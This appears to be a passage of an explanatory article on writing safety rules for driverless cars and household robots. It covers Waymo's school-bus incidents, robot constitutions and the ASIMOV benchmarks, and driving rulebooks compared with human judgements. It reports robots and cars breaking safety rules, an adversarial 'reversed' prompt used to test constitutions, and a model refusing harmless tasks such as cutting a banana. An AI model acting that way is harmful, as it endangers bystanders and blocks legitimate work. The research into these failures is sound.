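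Learning from demonstrations would have worked worse than learning from labels. Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, and only one was Waymo's. A program that learned from the other five would have treated passing a stopped school bus as normal. Elli's fit of the safe-distance formula to human driving had the same weakness. If researchers had instead shown people clips and asked whether the car should have waited, most people who knew the law would presumably have said yes. Waymo could also have replayed such clips after every software release to catch a change like the one in August.

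NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Until NHTSA publishes its findings, nobody outside Waymo can say how many of those incidents came from the ranking of the rules, misread signals or remote assistants.

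Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation. For example, the first event in Waymo's recall filing did not lead to one.

Later the same month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The school-bus formula would need only a small change to cover the police, requiring the car to stay stopped until the officer waves it on. But officers wave in many different ways, unlike flashing lights, which are either on or off, so most of the work would go into defining or learning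 what counts as a wave.

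## Written safety rules for household robots

RSS keeps cars apart, and engineers can give a robot arm a similar rule: stay clear of people and of everything except the object it is moving. The arm could obey that rule and still serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or leave a soft toy on a hot stove. Both examples come from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They use the term "semantic safety" for avoiding common-sense hazards like these, which depend on what things are as well as where they are.

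*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites US figures of 62 million injuries and nearly 250,000 preventable deaths in 2023. Typically more than half of such deaths happen at home, mostly from falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. Almost none of these accidents involved robots, so they don't show what robots will do. But a robot that cooks and fetches medicine will work around the same hazards, and collision avoidance doesn't protect against most of them.

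A collision check can miss some breakages. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The cord drags the pitcher off the table, though the arm never touches it.

Someone therefore has to write the missing rules, either as formulas or in ordinary language.

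### Formulas for jars, lids and drawers

Peng and colleagues chose formulas for ManiGuard, their collection of simulated tasks. One formula requires a jar to stay on the table until it is closed. The simulator measures each condition in a formula. For example, it uses the hinge angle to determine whether the jar is closed, and it counts the jar as dropped if it comes within about 5 cm of the floor.

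Before each run, a program turns the formula into a monitor. To check that the jar stays on the table until it is closed, the monitor starts in the state "not yet closed". If the robot closes the jar on the table, the monitor moves to "satisfied" and stops checking the table. If the jar leaves the table first, the monitor moves to "violated" and stays there. A robot that lifts the open jar, puts it back, closes it and then carries it to the right place still violates the rule, even though it completes the task.

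Peng and colleagues tested four neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements: π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, and SmolVLA. They trained each network further on 40 safe demonstrations of every task. They then ran each network three times on each of 1,000 scenarios. A fifth of the scenarios were the ordinary tasks, and the others each changed one thing, such as an object's colour or position, the wording of the instruction, or the room.

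The table gives results on the ordinary tasks for fine-tuned π0.5, which did best overall.

| Family (number of tasks) | What the robot must not do | Completed safely | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter (55): take an object from a crowded table | Drop, topple or spill anything | 80% | 0% |
| Cabinet (35): put an object in a drawer | Drop or topple anything | 0% | 30% |
| Stack (28): take an object out of a stack | Drop or topple anything | 20% | 25% |
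| Lid (30): put a lid on a container and move it | Lift it without the lid, or drop it | 10% | 2% |
| Jar (26): close a jar and move it | Lift it open, drop it or tip it | 27% | 38% |
| Dusty (26): clean a dish and pour food into it | Touch or drop the food | 0% | 27% |

Across all six families, the network completed 30% of runs safely, but that average overstates its performance on the other tasks because 132 of its 179 safe completions came from the clutter tasks, in which none of the networks ever broke the rule. Small changes could also undo what it had learned. It safely completed 21 of 78 runs on the jar tasks, but none when the researchers moved the jar to another part of the table.

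A robot can have a low violation rate because it does very little. Three of the four networks could also run without fine-tuning. They completed almost nothing and broke the rules in only 17–22% of runs, but in at least half of their safe runs they never touched a relevant object. When they touched one, they broke a rule 30–54% of the time. After fine-tuning, the four networks broke a rule in 21–42% of the runs in which they touched something. SmolVLA's overall violation rate rose from 17% to 37% because it touched things much more often.

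Measuring only task completion is also misleading. Fine-tuned π0 finished 11 of its 90 ordinary runs on the lid tasks, but broke the rule in 9 of those 11.

The formulas also omit some precautions. In the dusty tasks, cleaning the dish first is part of the goal rather than the safety rule, so a robot that pours food into a dirty dish fails the task without breaking any safety rule. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that "safe" in their results means only that the robot broke none of the rules they encoded.

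### Telling the robot the rule

The monitor counts violations but does not give the network the rule. Peng and colleagues therefore also trained versions of three networks with the rule included in the instruction, either in words or as a formula. The table gives the percentage of runs without a violation, counting only runs in which the robot touched something.

| Tasks | Network | No rule | Rule in words | Rule as a formula |
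|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar | π0.5 | 61% | 74% | 69% |
| Jar | GR00T N1.6 | 51% | 64% | 57% |
| Jar | SmolVLA | 30% | 42% | 33% |
| Stack | π0.5 | 70% | 62% | 63% |
| Stack | GR00T N1.6 | 38% | 31% | 41% |
| Stack | SmolVLA | 22% | 25% | 19% |

The rule in words helped all three networks by 11 to 13 points on the jar tasks, and the formula helped by 3 to 8, but neither version helped consistently on the stack tasks. Peng and colleagues suggest that stating a rule helps only when the network is already fairly good at the task, though they note that the two families of tasks differ in several ways.

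The comparison between words and formulas isn't quite fair, because the version in words also included a reason, that lifting an open jar would spill the contents, and the formula didn't. The differences are also small. Each jar figure comes from at most 78 runs, so 12 points is about nine runs. Even the instruction with no rule said to close the lid and then carry the jar, so the networks that did better would have been given the right order without the rule.

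A formula in an instruction loses its main advantage, precision, because the network can misinterpret it or fail to follow it, just as it can with a sentence. To benefit from that precision, engineers would have to connect the monitor to a shield like REVEL's and give the robot sensors that detect whether the jar is closed.

Peng and colleagues ran three of the networks on a real arm, with a human operator judging the violations, and compared twelve combinations of network and condition with matching simulations. The real and simulated rates of safe completion were strongly correlated (0.88), but the violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). Simulation could therefore help in choosing between networks, but it predicted poorly how often each one would break the rules.

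### Constitutions for robots

In 2009, roboticists explained why they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into a robot: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" The laws require a robot to avoid harming people, obey human orders, and protect itself, in that order of priority. Today's language models accept instructions in English, so engineers can put such rules at the start of a model's prompt. Sermanet and colleagues call a list of rules used this way a constitution.

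They wanted rules that came from concrete situations, so they had AI models generate them in four steps:

1. A program picks a frame from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices.
2. A model that handles both images and text proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator makes the change.
3. The model invents contexts for the new picture, along with good, bad and neutral instructions. Cutting off a table leg with the chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler.
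4. The model writes rules that would prevent the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

This produces far more rules than anyone could use. In the merging method that worked best, a program goes through the list and keeps a rule only if it causes no ethical conflict and the constitution doesn't already cover it.

Sermanet and colleagues also used 338,265 injury reports from American emergency departments, including one about a mother who accidentally gave her ten-year-old a teaspoon of synthetic dye. A model turned such reports into questions about whether an action is desirable. The method could also derive rules from the reports, but the robot constitutions in the experiments used only rules from the images. The injury questions therefore test whether those rules carry over to other hazards.

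Another process amends the rules automatically. A language model invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, writes an amendment for it, and repeats this until it finds no more problems or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so an amendment changes the absolute ban on injury into a duty to minimise harm.

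### Specific and general rules

Sermanet and colleagues built a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark to measure how often a model's judgments agree with people's. People voted on whether instructions were undesirable, and the model had to say whether each instruction violated its constitution. The score is the percentage of the model's answers that match the human verdicts, so guessing would score about 50%. The benchmark contains almost three million instructions but only 1,140 human labels.

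The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. This was meant to show how much of the guidance came from the written rules and how much from the model's own judgement. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal prompt | Reversed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
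| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two rules called "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the last row. The constitution in that row is about as long as a short novel, but with the normal prompt it did slightly worse than two general rules. The 32 unamended rules did worse than no constitution, although the comparison is imperfect because a model without a constitution had to judge instead whether the instruction was undesirable.

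Specific rules helped much more with the reversed prompt. A rule like "do not leave the fenced area" means the same thing whether a model's values are good or bad, unlike "do what a good person would do". Long constitutions are therefore a sensible precaution against a model whose judgement has gone wrong, but the experiments give little reason to prefer them for a model that is working normally.

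Amending rules didn't always help. Ten rounds of amendments reduced the average score of the Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, so the best score is probably partly due to luck.

In a live test, the model monitored a kitchen table through a camera. It correctly allowed using a knife on a banana and prohibited using one on a hand. Another time, it prohibited cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also prohibited cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. The researchers call the banana decision a failure of common sense but regard the egg decision as a moral question on which people disagree.

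### Newer versions of the benchmark

ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal and colleagues introduced in September 2025, tests whether models can apply such knowledge to pictures, videos and the limits of a particular robot. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% at naming the most likely injury in a written scenario. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, with a best score of 74%. The researchers removed written scenarios on which their five human raters disagreed too much, so these scores cover relatively clear cases and exclude questions like the one about the egg.

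The models did worst when they had to apply a rule to a picture. One rule allowed a robot to lift up to 10 kg with one arm and up to 20 kg with both, and the model had to point to objects the robot could safely lift. Across all rules of this kind, the models' violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%.

The model sometimes broke a rule it had understood. One rule prohibited touching anything hot from friction, and the model had to point to the items the rule allowed. In its written reasoning, it identified a smoking rope as the thing to avoid, but it then pointed to the rope because it had misread the request as asking for items that broke the rule. Jindal and colleagues trained this model on 200 more examples, in which it had to list every object and mark each one as allowed or forbidden. Its violation rate fell below that of every major model they had tested.

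Newer models have overtaken those from 2025. In July 2026, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's actions and passes them to other software to carry out. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. It could stop a humanoid robot when someone came close and restart it once the area was clear. When tested on finding the critical moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was right 91.3% of the time. Its average error was 0.96 seconds, which could still be long enough for a cup to overflow.

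The newest benchmark in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with the model. It tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). These abilities matter because a broad rule is useful only if the model can detect when it is unsure how to apply it.

### Few hazards or vague words

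The formula for jars is precise but narrow. It would let a robot put a closed jar on a hot stove or hand it to a baby. It is also too strict in places. In one task the jar holds a can of beans, which would hardly spill from an open jar, but the formula still forbids the robot to carry the jar open.

A rule such as "I should avoid harming living things" covers harm to a baby and many hazards that nobody has thought of. But what it forbids depends on the model that interprets it. On a set of questions about injuries, adding Asimov's Three Laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. Engineers who replace the model may therefore change what the rule forbids in practice without changing its wording. They also can't prove that a robot obeys the rule unless they first define "harming" and "living".

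Dalrymple and colleagues place constitutions at level 2 of their scale and hand-written formulas for a few properties at level 3. That order is reasonable for hazards that a formula covers. For other hazards, a rule in ordinary language that a model usually interprets correctly is better than no rule.

Designers can combine the two by having a model interpret the scene and set a precise limit, which ordinary software then enforces. Tsai and colleagues' CORE system does this for robots moving around a building. It infers rules from camera images, finds the areas they apply to and keeps the robot inside the resulting boundaries. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing a boundary, and none from failing to enforce a correct boundary. This fits the claim that specification is harder than enforcement, though 30 trials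 with one system is a small sample.

Tsai and colleagues also point out that a check can rely on outdated information. Suppose a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. If its task record lists the cloth as "cleaned", the robot could obey a rule against using dirty cloths and still smear paint on a pale chair. The rule would fail whether it was written as a formula or a sentence, because the error is in the robot's record. Tsai and colleagues recommend keeping the restriction on the cloth until the robot has fresh evidence that it is clean.

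Much research on robot planning starts after someone has chosen the rules. In *Coloring Between the Lines*, Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) list as a limitation that their method, like earlier work on safety and planning, assumes "that constraints are given and correct".

In one method, programmers write some of the constraints and the robot learns others from its user. For a robot that feeds people, programmers write the constraints that prevent collisions and keep movements physically possible. The robot learns the rest from the user's answers, such as which sauce they like and how much the arm may block their view. In an online study with 60 people, participants preferred the personalised choices at every meal after the first.

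The learned constraints can only narrow the choices that the written ones allow, so a robot that learns something wrong still can't do anything the programmers prohibited. But feedback can't loosen a written rule that is too strict, such as one that requires a lid on a jar holding a can of beans.

The robot also doesn't have to obey the learned constraints while it is exploring. Within the written limits, it deliberately tries options it is unsure about because it learns the most from them. This is harmless when the robot is choosing between ketchup and barbecue sauce. But in one simulation, Silver and colleagues use the same method to teach a robot how far a person in bed can reach for a book. If reaching too far could hurt the person, a programmer would need to write a limit before the robot started experimenting.

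## Hand-written driving rules compared with human judgements

Hand-written driving rules can be too strict in ways that it takes a person to notice, like a rule that requires a lid on a jar holding a can of beans. They also conflict, so engineers can write sensible rules and still rank them badly. Waymo's software, for example, ranked clearing the way for a school bus above waiting for it. To find such mistakes, researchers have compared the results of hand-written driving rules with thousands of human judgements.

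Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, proposed the framework that much of this work uses in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule r gives a trajectory x a violation score r(x), which is 0 if x obeys the rule and rises as the violation gets worse. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could score 1 for any speeding, but Censi and colleagues prefer a score such as the number of seconds spent above the limit, so that a car with a good reason to speed will do so only briefly. Their example rule against hitting people scores the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

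Unlike a constraint, a rule in a rulebook therefore never excludes a trajectory outright. If every trajectory is very bad, the car takes the least bad one.

Under the rulebook, trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that y violates more than x does. When the rules are ranked in a single order from most to least important, the comparison starts with the top rule, and each later rule matters only if the two trajectories tie on all the rules above it.

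One of the paper's examples has a car approaching an obstacle in its lane, with four ways to go on.

| Trajectory | Blocked? | Too close to the obstacle? | Crosses the lane line? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | No | Shortest |
| b | No | Yes | No | Second |
| c | No | No | Yes | Third |
| d | No | No | Yes | Longest |

Suppose that getting blocked is the worst violation, extra length is the least important, and clearance and lane keeping come in between, with no order between the two. Then a is the worst trajectory, and c beats d because it is shorter. But b can't be ranked against c or d, because b breaks only the clearance rule and they break only the lane rule. Censi and colleagues count this as an advantage, since designers can leave open the choices they don't care about. Engineers who do care can add the missing priority, and the order from best to worst is then b,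 c, d, a if lane keeping matters more, or c, d, b, a if clearance does.

Strict priorities can also have odd consequences. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding crashes that are the car's fault above avoiding crashes that are someone else's, so that the car hits an object in its own lane instead of swerving into oncoming traffic. Taken literally, the same order makes a terrible crash that is someone else's fault preferable to a scratch that is the car's fault.

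With n rules, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to put in order, which is 91 for 14 rules and 171 for 19. Many of these orderings follow from others. If avoiding collisions outranks clearance, and clearance outranks the speed limit, the experts don't have to rank collisions against speed separately. But the order of any of the 91 pairs might determine the choice between two trajectories, so the experts need to get all of them right.

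### The Reasonable Crowd

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested a rulebook of 14 driving rules against people's choices. The team, mostly from the driverless-car company Motional, built 92 traffic scenarios in a simulator, with 576 ways of driving through them. Sixty-five annotators recruited online watched pairs of videos of a car driving through the same scenario in two ways, and picked the video with the more reasonable driving. They compared 1,682 pairs and made 40,560 choices, or about 24 per pair.

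All the annotators reported at least 20,000 miles of driving in North America and passed a test on easy pairs. The scenarios were simpler than real traffic. The weather was always sunny, there were no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users never reacted to the car. The videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something.

Helou and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each trajectory. In each pair, the trajectory with the higher score counted as the "right" answer. A model's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which it picks that trajectory.

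Experts had written the rulebook without seeing the data. It could not rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because the experts had set no priority between passing too close to a vehicle on the left and passing too close to one on the right. On the other 1,564 pairs, its accuracy was 78.9%. To rank every pair, the researchers added a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the violation scores, and fitted it to the data.

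They compared this combination with logistic regression and a random forest, which learned entirely from the choices. Logistic regression gives each rule a weight and adds up the weighted scores. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. They tested each model on scenarios it had not seen in training.

| Model | All pairs | Pairs where more than 90% of annotators agreed | Pairs split 60–40 or closer |
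|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 93.3% | 60.9% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 90.4% | 54.3% |
| Rulebook with small decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% | 57.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 86.4% | 56.5% |

The median annotator agreed with the aggregate answer 84.1% of the time. The random forest came close to that, and the rulebook was about four points behind the forest. The results varied by two or three points from test to test, so even the four-point gap is not very reliable.

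The learned models also depended on the experts more than the comparison suggests, because their only input was the difference between two trajectories' scores on the same 14 hand-written rules. People had already decided what counts as too close and which side of the road is correct, and the models learned only how to weigh one violation against another. The experiment therefore compared hand-written and learned priorities among the same hand-written rules.

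### What the choices revealed about the rules

When the rulebook's result differed from the annotators' judgement, Helou and colleagues could look up which rule had decided the result. They found several apparent mistakes this way.

The rule about keeping clear of pedestrians who are off the road may have been too strict. In one pair of videos, the first showed a car changing lanes to keep the required distance from a pedestrian, and the second showed it staying in its lane and passing closer. The rulebook ranked the lane change higher, but all 14 annotators chose the video in which the car stayed in its lane.

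The rule for pedestrians on the road seemed too lenient towards fast cars. The required distance grew with the car's speed, but apparently not by enough. A car that passed slowly got a worse score than one that passed much faster, although 33 of 34 annotators preferred the slow one.

The experts had written a rule about yielding to vehicles, but rules about yielding to pedestrians on a crosswalk and about comfort were missing.

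The last problem was strict priority. In one video, the car drove much too close to a vehicle on its right. In the other, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked the second video lower because staying on the correct side had higher priority, regardless of the size of the violation. All 14 annotators preferred the second video. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-priority rule that fall below some threshold, which could be learned from data.

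Such findings are a good reason to collect human judgements even if nobody plans to train a model on them. An engineer can read the rule, see why it gave the wrong answer and change one number, but has no comparable way to explain the random forest's mistakes.

### A pedestrian or a vehicle

The learned models made a mistake that the rulebook could not have made. In one pair of videos, the car hit a vehicle in the first and a pedestrian in the second. Both the random forest and the logistic regression ranked the second video higher. The rulebook ranked it lower because its top rule, above avoiding vehicles, is to avoid hitting pedestrians and other unprotected road users.

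The models had learned from people's choices, but their outputs contradicted those choices. The annotators were not to blame, since 29 of 34 had chosen the crash with the vehicle.

A weighted sum can choose hitting a pedestrian over hitting a vehicle even when it gives pedestrians more weight. Suppose logistic regression has learned a weight of 3 for hitting pedestrians and 2 for hitting vehicles. If the car can either hit the pedestrian gently, for a violation score of 1, or hit the vehicle harder, for a score of 2, the totals are 3 and 4, so the model picks the crash with the pedestrian. A rulebook never adds the two scores, so no amount of damage to a vehicle can outweigh an injury to a pedestrian.

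Such an error barely changes the accuracy score, because each of the 1,682 pairs counts for the same 0.06 percentage points, even a pair about which lane looks tidier. The random forest's higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that it is safer than the rulebook, and Helou and colleagues say the rulebook is arguably better on this point.

The researchers could have given crashes more weight in training, but about 14% of the pairs already contained a collision. Pairs that set a pedestrian against a vehicle would teach the models most directly how to rank the two, but these were probably much rarer. Adding more of them only helps with conflicts that somebody has thought of. Helou and colleagues call it an open question how best to build the views of experts and regulators into a learned model.

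Strict priority isn't obviously right in every such case either. Under this rulebook, a car should choose a fatal head-on crash with another vehicle over a light knock to a pedestrian's elbow. Censi and colleagues' rule about energy transferred to human bodies would avoid that because it also includes the people in the other vehicle. But applying it would require estimating what a crash would do to people the car can barely see.

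Before Helou's experiment, Censi and colleagues had proposed combining the two approaches. Engineers write the safety rules by hand and give them top priority, then use data to set some of the lower rules and priorities. They say the system can then adapt to local driving habits "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data". That is true only to the extent that the top rules are correct and the car measures their scores properly. Cruise's robotaxi had the pedestrian's position wrong when it pulled over, and a collision rule at the top of a rulebook would have been applied to the same wrong position.

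### A second rulebook on the same data

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote a new rulebook in *ScenicRules* and tested it on the Reasonable Crowd pairs. They formalised 19 rules, many in signal temporal logic. Because 19 rules can have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, they ranked groups of rules instead of individual rules. Rules about collisions and other immediate dangers come first, followed by rules about staying on the correct part of the road. They left out the groups for progress and passenger comfort because the dataset didn't suit those groups.

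| Specification | Agreement with the annotators | Tested on data not used for fitting? |
|---|---|---|
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | Yes |
| New rulebook as written | 80.9% | No fitting |
| New rulebook with tuned parameters | 81.8% | Yes |
| Random forest | 82.3% | Yes |
| New rulebook with priorities tuned for each scenario | 85.1% or 86.0% | Apparently not |

The new rulebook needed no training and did about as well as the random forest. Chang and colleagues say they designed it independently of the dataset, but they took many of their rules from earlier work that included the Reasonable Crowd paper, and Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn co-wrote both papers. They could therefore have learned from the first rulebook's mistakes. That is good engineering, but it makes the 80.9% result a weaker test of what experts can do without data.

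Tuning the parameters, such as the clearance distances, added only 0.9 points overall, even though wrong thresholds are easy to illustrate with striking pairs.

The highest figures come from giving each of the 92 scenarios its own order of priorities. Chang and colleagues kept the safety-critical group at the top and rearranged the others. Allowing swaps only between neighbouring groups gave 85.1%, and allowing any swap gave 86.0%.

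These two figures appear to come from the same judgements that the researchers used for tuning. Their algorithm takes a set of labelled pairs, tries different orders and keeps the one that agrees best with the labels. The paper describes a separate test set for the tuned parameters but none for the tuned priorities. The ScenicRules documentation, *Evaluation against Human Preferences*, says that tuning in general uses a "training split" but doesn't say how these figures were measured.

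Four groups can go in 24 different orders, and each scenario has only about 18 pairs on average, so picking the best order for each scenario will usually raise the score somewhat even if the choice is mostly luck. A car on the road would also meet new scenarios that nobody had labelled, so it would need some other way to decide which order applies. The gain from 81% to 86% is therefore best read as an upper limit on what rearranging these groups could achieve on this dataset.

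One of the rearrangements does look sensible. In a scenario where several pedestrians walk close to the car, under the original rulebook the car would swerve to keep its distance from them. Annotators mostly wanted it to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rules should distinguish between gaps closed by the car and gaps closed by someone else. RSS makes the same distinction when assigning blame.

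### The car's centre or its whole body

The wording of a single rule also matters. In Chang and colleagues' rulebook, a car is on the correct side of the road only if its whole body is. They tried a version that checks only the centre of the car, which allows a car 1.8 m wide to have up to 0.9 m of its body over the line.

This one change altered the rulebook's preference on 69 pairs and reduced agreement from 81.0% to 78.9%. The loss is more than twice the gain from tuning all the parameters. Both versions are reasonable readings of "drive on the correct side", and someone writing the rule might not notice they were choosing between them.

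Other changes had less effect on the verdicts. The original score for clearance from other vehicles was the worst violation at any moment. Replacing it with the sum of violations over the whole trajectory, which gives more weight to a long series of slightly close passes, changed six preferences. Another change was to judge whether a vehicle was in front, to the left or to the right from the direction the car was pointing instead of the path it was about to take. This changed only 23 preferences, but it changed which rule decided the outcome in 251 cases. The explanation a rulebook gives for a car's behaviour can therefore change even when the verdict stays the same, which is a problem for anyone who relies on that explanation.

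### Models that decide which rules apply

If priorities depend on the situation, a model could learn to recognise the situation. Recent work on driving scores tries this. EPDMS, a common hand-written score, gives a car points for things like making progress and keeping to its lane, then multiplies the total by penalties for collisions and other serious violations. Its lane rule fails any car that is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. A driver can easily break this rule by moving over to pass a stopped van.

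In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected pairs on which they expected this score to disagree with human judgement. The score matched the human choice on 41.4% of them, below the 50% expected by chance. A model they trained on similar pairs, using both images and text, matched it on 76.0%.

The researchers looked for pairs on which the rules would do badly, so the 41.4% figure is weak evidence about ordinary driving. The human judgements are also limited, since a single annotator, the paper's main author, labelled the test pairs. One trajectory in every pair came from a real human driver, and the annotator preferred it 78% of the time. Someone who knew which trajectory that was and always picked it would have matched the annotator more often than the trained model did. The model also changed its answer on 18% of the pairs when the order of the two trajectories was swapped,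 which can't happen with a rulebook.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hand-written rules and trains a model to decide which of them apply. If a car crosses into the opposite lane to get around roadworks, the model can switch off the lane rule, and ordinary software then computes the remaining scores. On the 862 of Song and colleagues' test pairs that remained after ambiguous ones were removed, this method agreed with the human choice 82.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for EPDMS.

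The model learned from human drivers' trajectories when to ignore a rule. If annotators called the driving reasonable but it scored low on a rule, the training data marked that rule as irrelevant there. This is a sensible way to find exceptions to lane keeping, but the model can switch off seven rules, including the one about collisions. The method also takes a weighted average of the remaining rules, so a collision no longer multiplies the whole score. This may do little harm when grading recorded drives, which is all that Sun and colleagues tested. They also suggest using the score to train driving software, and for that it would be safer to take the collision rule out of the model's control, as Censi and colleagues' approach would.

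Another option is to replace the rules entirely with human judgements. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations and scores a planned trajectory by how close it is to trajectories that human raters have graded. Song and colleagues object that there is no public scoring guide, so outsiders can't tell why one trajectory gets a 7 and another an 8.

### What 80% agreement means

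The annotators often disagreed. In the Reasonable Crowd data, more than 90% of them chose the same video on 763 of the 1,682 pairs, but on 180 pairs the split was 60–40 or closer. The right answer on those close pairs is uncertain. If 55% of all drivers would prefer one video, a vote among 24 of them will favor the other video about a quarter of the time, and some votes will be tied.

Chang and colleagues attribute much of their rulebook's 20% disagreement to differences among the annotators, since a typical annotator matched the crowd only 84% of the time. That is partly right, but 84% isn't a ceiling, because a model that learned what most people prefer could match the crowd more often than any one person does. The disagreements also weren't all on contested pairs, judging from the breakdown for the earlier rulebook with its decision tree. About a quarter of that rulebook's errors were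 on pairs where more than nine in ten annotators agreed. It got roughly 100 of those 763 pairs wrong, while the random forest got about 50 wrong. These are the errors to study first, since human disagreement can't explain them.

Helou and colleagues gave the learned models only the winning answer for each pair, not how close the vote was, yet the models tended to be less confident on the pairs that divided people. A car could use this lower confidence to recognise a contested choice, whereas a rulebook gives the same kind of answer whether the vote was 14–0 or 8–6.

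### Is the majority right about safety?

The annotators chose the more reasonable of two drives, which was not necessarily the safer one. Even a drive that is both more reasonable and safer than the other may be unacceptable. Majorities can also be wrong about safety, as the five human drivers in Austin were when they passed the stopped school bus.

Videos make this worse by showing only one outcome. All 14 annotators preferred the car that passed close to a pedestrian beside the road to the car that changed lanes. In the video, the pedestrian stayed off the road. Keeping a distance guards against the rare pedestrian who steps out, and a viewer who has just watched nothing happen may find the precaution excessive. The annotators may have been right that the threshold was too strict, but their votes are weak evidence for it. Data on how often pedestrians step out and how quickly the car can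 stop would be much better evidence.

Votes are more informative about manners. Whether a car should hold its course among pedestrians or edge away from them depends partly on what other people expect, and asking people is a good way to find out. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations decide, after public discussion, which rules take priority when they conflict. That would give weight to people who know about accident rates and to people who get hit by cars. An online panel of experienced drivers may not represent either group.

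If safety rules are kept out of the vote, someone must decide which rules count as safety rules. Censi and colleagues consider the minimum clearance from an obstacle a good candidate for learning from data, because it varies with local driving culture. But in RSS, the minimum distance from the car ahead prevents the crash.

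## Learning temporal-logic formulas from judged trajectories, and whether people can read them

A minimum clearance is a single number in a formula, like the 2 in "always stay at least 2 m from the child", so engineers can write the formula and fit the number to data. Elli fitted the RSS distance to the gaps that drivers kept, but nobody had said which of those gaps were safe. Alternatively, people can label whole runs as safe or unsafe, and a program can search for an STL formula that is true of the safe runs and false of the unsafe ones. Researchers call this specification mining.

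### Limits from labelled runs

Suppose a robot has carried the jar past the child four times. Its closest distances to the child were 0.9, 1.4, 2.6 and 3.1 m, and people labelled the two closer runs unsafe and the other two safe. Any limit between 1.4 and 2.6 m fits these labels, so the program has no basis for choosing 2.5 m over 1.5 m. If it picks 1.5 m, a controller that learns to finish quickly will pass the child at about that distance. People may then label the new run unsafe, which rules out the 1.5 m limit.

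Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a loop that alternates between learning the limits and learning the controller:

1. A person supplies a formula with blanks for the limits, along with ten safe runs and ten unsafe ones.
2. A program fills in the blanks. It looks for the limits that minimise the average of two error rates, which are the share of safe runs that the formula rejects and the share of unsafe runs that it accepts.
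3. A controller learns by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for breaking the current formula.
4. The trained controller produces 50 new runs, and an expert labels them.
5. The loop returns to step 2 until enough of the new runs are safe. The target was 90% on two tasks and 75% on the hardest.

The loop is better at correcting a limit that is too loose than one that is too strict. If the program picks 2.5 m when 1.8 m would do, the controller stays 2.5 m away, people label every run safe, and learning stops.

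The table compares the learned formulas with the true ones on three simulated tasks. The last three columns give the average number of violations per run at the end of training for a controller trained with no safety rule, with the true formula, and with the learned formula.

| Task | True limits | Learned limits | No rule | True formula | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
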